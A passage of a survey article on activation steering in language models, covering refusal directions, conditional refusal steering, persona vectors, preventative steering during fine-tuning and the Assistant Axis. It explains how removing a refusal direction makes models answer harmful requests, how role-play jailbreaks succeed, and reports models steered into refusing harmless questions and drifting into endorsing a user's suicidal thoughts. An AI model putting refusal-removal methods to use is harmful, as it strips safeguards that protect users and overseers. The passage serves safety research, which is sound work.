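The vectors compared well with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised the multiple-choice score more than a prompt did for four behaviours and less for the other three, including refusal. Using both raised the score beyond the prompt alone for five of the seven. However, Panickssery and colleagues tried only a few prompts and say better ones might have closed the gap.

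Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the questions used to compute the vectors raised the free-text scores for five of the seven behaviours more than steering did. For survival instinct, training the model on the opposite answers reduced the score from 4.75 to zero, while subtracting the vector only reduced it to 4.28. Steering did better on myopic reward and on sycophancy, where fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers failed to carry over to free text. For three behaviours, steering a fine-tuned model moved its scores further in both directions. For refusal, however, adding the vector after fine-tuning lowered the score from 5.34 to 4.42.

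Panickssery and colleagues report that steering had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, the 13-billion model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would give 0.50, and the drop to 0.57 removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. That drop came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is how a developer would want to use it. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability nearly as much.

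The team also found that vectors from the Llama 2 base model worked on the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Chat training seems to leave the representation of these behaviours largely intact in those layers. Directions from base models may therefore remain useful after chat training, although the size of their effect can change, as Alpaca and Vicuna show.

### A single direction for refusal

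The CAA refusal vector failed in free text, but Arditi and colleagues successfully steered refusal in the same 7-billion-parameter model. They derived their vector from full instructions instead of multiple-choice answers, and added it to the prompt's tokens as well as the response's. The vector's source and where researchers add it probably matter more here than the model's size.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, taken at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave a candidate direction. The paper selected the one that changed refusal most reliably on separate instructions with little effect on other behaviour.

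Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and almost none of 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced refusal of the harmful requests and led to unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to give the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Both interventions worked across this range of models, so the direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

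The effect of removing the refusal direction varied more between model families than between sizes. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters complied with 79%, 84% and 78% after the researchers removed the direction. Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters complied with 23%, 7% and 4% when given their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and with 80%, 61% and 63% without it. Compliance fell with each increase in size only for Llama 2 with the prompt, so these results don't show that larger models generally resist the intervention. The Llama 2 results also suggest that a written instruction can make a model refuse even after the direction is removed.

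Removing the direction had little effect on general abilities. For the largest model in each family, the MMLU score changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by between −0.7 and +1.5. Only the TruthfulQA score fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a chat model's caution helps it avoid false answers. This partial dependence on caution is another reason not to treat TruthfulQA scores as a measure of honesty.

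Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, and warned that the finding might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They were also unsure whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

### Does one direction suffice?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found many directions that made refusal steadily more likely as the steering strength increased, but whose removal left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Some formed a cone, a region of activation space in which every direction controls refusal.

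Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for refusal directions that were unaffected by interventions on the others. They found several, so refusal does not depend on a single mechanism.

The improved directions also changed the apparent relation between model size and side effects. The table shows how far TruthfulQA scores fell when the researchers removed each kind of direction from Qwen2.5 models.

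| Qwen2.5 model | Loss with mean-difference direction | Loss with gradient-found direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3B | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 14B | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The largest model lost about twice as much as the smallest with the mean difference, but all four lost nearly the same amount with the gradient-found direction. At least on this benchmark, the loss grew with model size because of how the researchers found the direction, not because larger models are generally more fragile.

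*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examines what the refusal direction represents. Activations at the last token of an instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model will refuse. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusal, but the two had opposite effects on the reply in a task the researchers designed. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

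Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a question is incomplete or calls for an ability they lack. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values on the Gemma model were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

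Despite these differences, adding any of the directions produced a similar trade-off. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removal was more selective, since taking out the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly.

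A single vector is therefore enough to push a model towards or away from refusing harmful requests, but models don't represent refusal along just one direction. These later experiments covered models of at most 14 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the number of separate directions grows with model size.

Newer models have been less straightforward to steer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, disrupts simple refusal steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports partial success in repeating a refusal-steering result on four more models. Adding the vector made a Gemma model refuse about 34% of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model refused 53%, but its outputs in the accompanying tests did not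 pass inspection. The researchers say that tuning the vectors for each model might help, so these results are weak evidence that newer models are harder to steer.

### Adding refusal only where it is wanted

A refusal vector that acts on every prompt has little practical use. *PatchBench* (2026), which includes this kind of steering as a comparison, notes that it can produce high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsens answers to harmless ones. The coefficient is also hard to set in advance. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA does not account for how strongly the model already tends to refuse, so the same coefficient can lead to different behaviour on different prompts.

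Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a test that decides whether to steer. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector c to recognise a type of prompt as well as the usual vector v to cause refusal:

h' = h + f(s) · αv

Here s measures how closely the activations h align with c. The function f returns 1 if s falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. If f returns 1, the refusal vector steers everything the model writes from then on. To compute c for harmful requests, the researchers contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless ones. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups.

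On 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones, CAST raised a Qwen 1.5 chat model's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from 0 to only 2.2% for harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model that seldom refuses, the rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

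Most of this selectivity comes from the condition vector, which classifies prompts. These tests were easy because the new harmful prompts belonged to the same 45 categories as the ones used to build the vector, and both sets of harmless prompts came from the same dataset. Harmful requests from other categories, or harmless ones that sound dangerous, would be a harder test.

Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them into rules, such as refusing both hate speech and legal questions, or refusing everything except health questions. Turner and colleagues had failed to make GPT-2-XL follow a conditional rule, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because in CAST the software around the model applies the rule and the vector itself is unconditional. The rules worked best for categories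 that differ clearly from the rest. A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Rules that removed refusal for some categories could also weaken rules that added it for others.

Later methods vary the steering gradually instead of switching it on or off. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a steering vector that depends on the prompt, with a constraint meant to leave harmless prompts almost unaffected. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes other variants, including AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength according to separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *ALTSTEER* also adds a second vector that steers the model towards offering a constructive alternative after it has refused.

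## Persona and character steering in open chat models

In 2025, researchers extended steering from topics, answers and refusals to the character a chat model presents, such as how readily it flatters people or whether it still describes itself as an AI. Panickssery and colleagues had already steered sycophancy and hallucination, but they computed their vectors from the letters of multiple-choice answers, whereas the later methods use whole answers written in character. No answer key or word list can score character, so most of these results depend on scores from another language model.

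### From a written description to a vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, automated the process in *Persona Vectors*. They tested it on open chat models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly with the unwanted traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

The process starts with a written definition of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines hallucination as making up facts to seem knowledgeable when the model is unsure. A language model uses this definition to write pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and questions that could bring out the trait. The chat model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model discards the answers that don't match their prompt. Researchers then average the activations over every token of the remaining answers and take the mean difference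 between the two sets at each layer, which they call a persona vector (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, *Shifting the Gradient*, 2026). Unlike CAA, this method lets the two sets of answers differ in any number of ways and relies on averaging to remove differences unrelated to the trait.

Grant and colleagues measure a trait using the original procedure. The model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each, and GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. A separate score measures coherence.

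Adding the vectors changes the text in obvious ways. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* shows a model inventing a recipe for Martian soup when steered towards hallucination and lavishing praise when steered towards sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives examples of steering towards evil. In one, the model continued a sentence about a person who discovers a flaw in a system, and had him use the flaw to wreak havoc on the world. The judge scored the continuation 90 for evil and 88 for coherence.

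Subtracting a trait's vector also reduces the trait, at least in models that show little of it to begin with. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The unsteered models scored between 4 and 34 for these traits, and steering brought every score below 6. Coherence stayed above 89 except in Llama steered away from hallucination, where it fell to 40 at the highest strength.

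According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that steering a model with persona vectors at inference, while the model is in use, to counteract unwanted traits also made it less intelligent. This is one reason the researchers looked for a way to use the vectors only during training.

### Adding a trait during training to prevent it

In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine and reports that it caused little or no loss on MMLU.

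Steering a model towards evil during training leaves it less evil once the steering is removed. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make the training text more probable, and if that text is malicious, the adjustments move the model's activations along the evil direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model starts at 2 along this direction and predicts the text best at 10. Ordinary fine-tuning moves it from 2 to 10. If the researchers add a steering vector of size 8 throughout training, the total is already 10, so training leaves the model's own contribution at 2. If they add 12, the total is 14, and training lowers the model's contribution to −2. When they remove the vector, the model has less of the trait than it did before training.

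Grant and colleagues found signs of this correction in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the cosine similarity between the evil vector and the direction in which training would move the activations. The similarity was 0.012 without steering, so training pushed towards evil, and −0.021 with the vector added, so training pushed away from it. After training with the vector, the model's own activations lay further from evil than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had moved them closer.

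They also tested the idea that the vector works by accounting for the evil in the data, so that less remains to be learned. In that case, adding it should improve the model's predictions and so lower the loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. If ε is the steering strength and L the total loss, then

dL/dε = Σ ∇L · v

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at each token, and the sum runs over all steered tokens. The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the gradient along v changes sign, which was about 0.75 here. Above that strength, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, and training pushes back. At a strength of 2, the vector made predictions worse, about as much as a random vector did, yet it still protected the model. Pushing back against an excess probably explains more of the effect than accounting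 for the data does.

The correction is only part of the explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector during preventative steering, the final evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, well below the 90 that the model reached without protection. The vector's direction does matter, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

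### How well preventative steering works

Preventative steering lowered the evil score of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on strongly malicious data from 91.7 to 33.3 at a strength of 2, and to 2.8 at a strength of 9. It lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 56.2 at a strength of 1.5, but the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Stronger steering also blocks harmless learning. Grant and colleagues trained the model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters, so a selective method would prevent the malice and keep the capitals. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals without preventative steering, and 50.8% with it at a strength of 2. Strengths of 3 and above prevented most of the malice but also most of the capitals.

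*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Across four such datasets, adding an evil vector while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 96.6% on average. On the bad medical advice dataset, the share of misaligned answers fell from 19.75% to 0.17%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern.

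Preventative steering didn't impair ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic with redefined operators, and improved accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Without steering, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at a strength of 5, probably because the vector worsens the answers the model learns from.

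Chen and Arditi (2025, *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*) looked for side effects of preventative steering when the training data are harmless. Tang and colleagues point out that the case for the method rested on capability tests, and they also tested whether models still refuse harmful requests. They trained three models to be sycophantic or to hallucinate, which raised their trait scores to between 89 and 100. They then repeated the training with preventative steering. The table gives the trait scores at the highest steering strength and shows how many of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded after hallucination training.

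| Model | Sycophancy score, steered | Hallucination score, steered | Harmful requests that succeeded, unsteered | Harmful requests that succeeded, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Training on made-up answers seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector mostly reversed this. That side effect was beneficial, but steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points as steering strength increased, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed these changes. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the steering layer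 for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling from the 7-billion one instead of searching for it, so the differences between the two Qwen models are weak evidence about the effect of size.

### A map of 275 characters

Each persona vector represents one trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared hundreds of characters to find where the helpful assistant that chat models normally present lies among all the characters a model can play. It used larger models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

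The researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model. The model being studied answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still calling itself an AI, or not played it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from the first two groups separately, so one role could yield two vectors.

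They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions, far fewer than the number of roles, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

The first direction was almost the same in all three models. Ghosts, bards and tricksters lay towards one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end. The models agreed less on the other directions, where the default assistant was somewhere in the middle. Gemma's third direction, for example, was nearly perpendicular to those of Qwen and Llama.

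For steering, Lu and colleagues used a simpler version of this direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the vectors for fully played roles. They recommend it over the first principal component because that component may not have the same meaning in another model.

The axis partly predates chat training. When the researchers added the axis from chat models to the matching base models, the base models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Chat training seems to have built the assistant partly from human characters that the model could already represent.

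### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues first steered by adding a constant vector at one middle layer for every token, scaled to the average length of the residual stream. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist, its unsteered answer named Alibaba as its developer, but its steered answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

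Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to misuse. The researchers tested 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. These succeeded on unsteered models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Constant addition considerably reduced harmful answers, and the models mostly gave harmless advice on the same subject instead of refusing.

Models can also move along the axis without a deliberate attack, which the paper calls persona drift. Lu and colleagues had frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under study stayed close to the assistant persona when the conversation was about code or editing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. A model's position on the axis after each turn depended mainly on the user's latest message.

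Drift makes harmful behaviour more likely, but a model can drift without behaving harmfully. In a separate test, the further a model's first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis measures distance from the assistant but carries little information about which character replaces it. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet demons gave more harmful answers.

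### Activation capping

Constant addition pushes every token towards the assistant, including tokens that are already there. Activation capping sets a minimum instead:

h' = h − v̂ · min(h · v̂ − τ, 0)

Here v̂ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If h · v̂ is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v̂ to raise h · v̂ to τ.

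For example, let v̂ = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 5. A token with h = (3, 0, 4) is 2 below τ along v̂, so capping changes it to (5, 0, 4), while a token with h = (6, 0, 4) is unchanged. Adding a constant (2, 0, 0) would also correct the first token, but it would move the second to (8, 0, 4). Directional ablation would set the first component of both tokens to zero. CAST, the conditional method of Lee and colleagues, also leaves some inputs unchanged, but it switches a fixed vector on or off for a whole reply, whereas capping adjusts each token only as much as needed to reach τ.

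Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ using 912,000 answers from the default assistant and the various roles. The 25th percentile worked best, and it was close to the default assistant's average. Capping therefore probably makes small changes to many ordinary answers as well as large changes to answers that have drifted. Capping also had to cover several layers to be useful, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

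With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. This is a better trade-off than most steering methods achieve, but it may be overstated because the researchers chose the layers and threshold to balance results on these kinds of test. The jailbreaks also succeeded so often without capping that more than a quarter would still work after a 60% reduction.

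The evidence on drift comes from a few conversations replayed with the same user messages. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even as the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, it answered more cautiously. In another, Llama endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model treated them as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These are large improvements, but a real user might have responded differently to the capped answers.

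In principle, capping should have fewer side effects than constant addition because it leaves tokens above the threshold unchanged. These experiments can't show how large that advantage is, because constant addition was applied to one middle layer and capping to 8 or 16 later ones. A fixed threshold may also fail outside the conditions it was set in. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that vectors for the assistant character were about half as long in languages with little training data as in those with plenty, and less closely aligned with the English axis, so a threshold set in English could correct too much or too little in other languages.

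### More than a thousand concept pairs

The number of concepts researchers can steer has grown quickly because language models now write the contrasting texts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) adapted a method Anthropic had used to find emotion vectors in Claude. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and described each in a sentence or two. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. The stories, about two million in total, cost roughly $500.

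The researchers computed each vector as the mean difference between the two sets of stories. With only eight stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories fairly reliably, but their directions varied with the choice of stories. Two vectors computed from different stories had a cosine similarity of just 0.39 to 0.47, which rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per side. Vectors from one or a few pairs, like those in the GPT-2-XL experiments, may therefore depend heavily on which texts were chosen.

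They tested steering on 1,035 of the pairs in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 24 neutral prompts per pair and relative strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. A judge scored the answers, and they combined the scores with the same harmonic mean that Yang and colleagues used. At each model's best layer and strength, the average score out of 2 was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

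These averages show that steering works on a far wider range of concepts than the seven behaviours Panickssery and colleagues tried. The range grew because contrast data became easier to generate. However, the averages can hide pairs that respond poorly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering was most reliable for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text, and least effective for unconventional styles or those that appear only in parts of a text. The similar scores also don't show how scale affects steering, because all three models have 8 to 9 billion parameters and nobody has yet run these 1,035 pairs on a much larger model.

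Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering against the safety-related directions that jailbreaks had shifted. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 and Llama's from 0.340 to 0.201. Random vectors lowered Qwen's score to 0.377 but barely affected Llama's. About a third of the improvement on Qwen may therefore have come from disturbing a fragile attack rather than from the specific directions used.

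### What a judge's score can establish

Judge models are most useful for comparing conditions within one study. Grant and colleagues rescored their answers with a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and the results kept the same order. Lu and colleagues found 91.6% agreement between their judge's verdicts on harmful answers and a person's on 200 samples. When a persona vector changes a score far more than a random vector of the same length, it has almost certainly changed the text in the way the definition describes.

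Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores depend on the judge. A sycophancy score of 60 for a 7-billion-parameter model in one study and 40 for a 70-billion-parameter model in another would therefore not show that the larger model was easier to steer.

A judge scores the text, which may not reveal the character of the model that wrote it. In another example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the prompt was about a man called Alex taking revenge, and the steered model described him as a remorseless psychopath. The judge gave this description 95 for evil, although a novelist could have written the same passage. Hallucination is also hard to score, because a judge without reference material can miss a plausible invented fact.

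Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because they apply only to the prompts that researchers tried. The clearest example is inoculation prompting, which is similar to preventative steering but uses words instead of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers told a model to be malicious during training and removed the instruction afterwards, which greatly reduced emergent misalignment. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that this protection can depend on the system prompt. By default, models trained with one such prompt gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for unprotected models, but the rate rose to as much as 13% under some other system prompts. Preventative steering may depend on context too, since Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil that remained after training disappeared when they changed the system prompt.

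## The same method tried on models of different sizes

The most direct evidence on scale comes from applying one steering method to several models that differ mainly in size. Few researchers have done this, and their results disagree. Steering towards or away from refusal had less effect in larger Llama 2 models. In Llama 3, steering worked equally well at both sizes tested, but the larger model tolerated much higher coefficients. One team found newer and larger models easier to steer, while in another test, steering larger models towards a false fact failed. The researchers also used different methods to find their vectors, steered different numbers of layers and set the strength differently, and these choices can change the results as much as size does.

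### Why size could help or hurt

Steering should become easier in larger models if their representations of different concepts overlap less. A vector for one concept would then carry less of the others, so researchers could make it stronger before side effects appeared. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that concepts overlapped less in its models' activations as training computation grew a thousandfold. However, Guide Labs trained these models to be interpretable from the start, so the trend may not hold for ordinary models.

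Larger models also represent each token with more numbers, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B and 0.011 for the 8,192 of Llama 2 70B. The difference is small, and a larger model probably has more concepts to represent.

Some concepts are also easier to detect in a larger model's activations. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to detect untruthful text. The classifiers did better than GPT-4o prompted to judge the text when they used activations from Llama 3.3 70B, but not when they used activations from Llama 3.1 8B. But a direction that is good for detection isn't always good for steering, as *The Agent Knew* found with lies.

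However, larger models have more layers, and the layers after the steering point can dilute the added vector. Suppose researchers add a vector of length 10 where the residual stream has length 50, giving the vector a relative strength of 0.2. If later layers increase the residual stream's length to 200 without amplifying the vector, the vector's relative strength falls to 0.05. Later layers can also amplify the change, so more layers don't necessarily weaken the effect.

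Larger models may also be more redundant. If a model retrieves the same fact in several places, it can still answer correctly when the activations in one of them are changed. A more capable model may also detect that its text has gone wrong and correct it, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes does explicitly in its output.

Both arguments could be right. A larger model might yield a cleaner vector but need it added at more layers, or at a greater strength, to change its behaviour. Steering one layer at a fixed strength would then seem to work worse as models grow, while steering many layers at a strength tuned for each model could work better.

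### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues tested the first of those set-ups in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They applied CAA to the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about refusal. One example is a request for help stealing money, with a refusal and an offer of tips as the two answers. They computed a refusal vector for every layer and scaled each one to the average length of the differences in their data. They then added or subtracted the vectors at every token position, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed.

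The peak effect, meaning the largest change at any layer, fell as the models grew. The researchers summarised the fall with an exponential curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a peak effect of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. More than 90% of the fall therefore occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the effect hardly changes from 13 to 70 billion.

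The curve has three constants fitted to three points, so it would match almost any results that fell steeply and then levelled off. No fourth model was available to test it. It also gives an impossible prediction outside the range of the data: an effect of 1.36 for a model the size of GPT-2-XL, when a probability can't change by more than 1. The results are better read as a difference between one small model and two larger ones than as a scaling law.

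Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in larger models dilutes the vector's effect, but the layer counts don't fit this explanation well. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, and steering worked best about 40% of the way through, which leaves roughly 19, 24 and 48 later layers. The effect more than halved when the number of later layers rose from 19 to 24, then barely changed when that number doubled to 48.

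Arditi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed the refusal direction from the same three models. Without a system prompt, the removal again worked better on the 7-billion model than on the other two, while their Qwen models showed no such drop. The cause may therefore be specific to the Llama 2 models, such as how strongly safety training affected each of them.

Subtracting the refusal vector had a larger effect than adding it at all three sizes. Ali and colleagues think that chat training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, which left more room to reduce it than to increase it. The best layers for adding and for subtracting were two apart in the 7-billion-parameter model, one apart in the 13-billion and identical in the 70-billion. Ali and colleagues take this as a possible sign that larger models keep features more distinct and allow more precise steering. But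 the comparison rests on one behaviour and one sweep per model, so a shift of a layer or two could easily be chance.

### The same peak effect in Llama 3

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct. Ali also worked on this study, which covers more behaviours and a range of steering strengths. The researchers computed CAA vectors for personality traits such as openness and neuroticism, for political bias, and for safety-related behaviours such as corrigibility and power-seeking. They steered at a single layer, and the best was layer 15 in the smaller model and layer 29 in the larger.

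On multiple-choice questions like those used to compute the vectors, steering had the same peak effect in both models. It raised the share of matching answers at coefficients up to about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and up to about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's graph as a horizontally stretched copy of the smaller one's and conclude that larger models are more robust to damage from steering.

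A difference in units could produce the same stretch. If the vector in the larger model were a third as long relative to the residual stream, a coefficient of 6 there would have the same relative strength as a coefficient of 2 in the smaller model, and the two models would be equally robust. Hao and colleagues used raw coefficients, so their comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

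They also tested 540 new questions, some open-ended, that were closer to what users might ask. Steering had no clear effect on behaviour in either model. Coherence fell much faster in the 8-billion-parameter model as the coefficient increased, which again suggests that the larger model was more robust. But Llama 3 70B Instruct, one of the two models under test, judged all these answers and may have given higher scores to text like its own.

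The results on general knowledge show the opposite pattern. Hao and colleagues steered both models at a coefficient of 2 and tested them on a small subset of MMLU. The table shows the average change in score relative to the unsteered model, for vectors computed from different numbers of examples.

| Model | 1 example | 5 examples | 21 examples | 55 examples | 89 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
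| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | +3.2% | +2.1% | +3.2% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −9.0% | −13.8% | −7.4% | −8.4% |

The larger model lost more accuracy at every sample size, even though its coefficient was well within its usable range. Steering is unlikely to have improved the smaller model's knowledge, so that model's small gains give a rough idea of the noise. Losses of 7 to 14% are harder to attribute to noise. The larger model may keep writing fluently while losing accuracy, and a coherence score would then not reflect the damage. Using more examples reduced the loss in both models, but going beyond about 80 to 100 helped little.

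One result suggests that a poor vector works better in larger models. The researchers also computed ActAdd vectors from single pairs of short descriptions, such as "Actively defer authority to humans to avoid centralized influence" and its opposite. Adding these vectors moved the answers to multiple-choice questions in the intended direction in the 70-billion-parameter model but not in the 8-billion-parameter one, possibly because the larger model connects the descriptions and the questions to the same underlying concept.

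### Larger models and 512 concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues found vectors in a different way and steered almost every layer. Their full study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026 and covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. Patringenaru (2026) reports in *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* that the team tested some of the largest open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and wrote that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They could not test closed models such as Claude.

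To find a vector for a fear of marriage, researchers start with several hundred prompts that ask the model about general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". They begin half of the prompts with an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. They then train a recursive feature machine (RFM), a type of predictor, to predict from the activations at one layer whether the prompt had the instruction.

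The RFM first predicts a prompt's label from other prompts with similar activations. It then measures how the prediction would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction, which is the gradient ∇f, and combines the gradients in a matrix:

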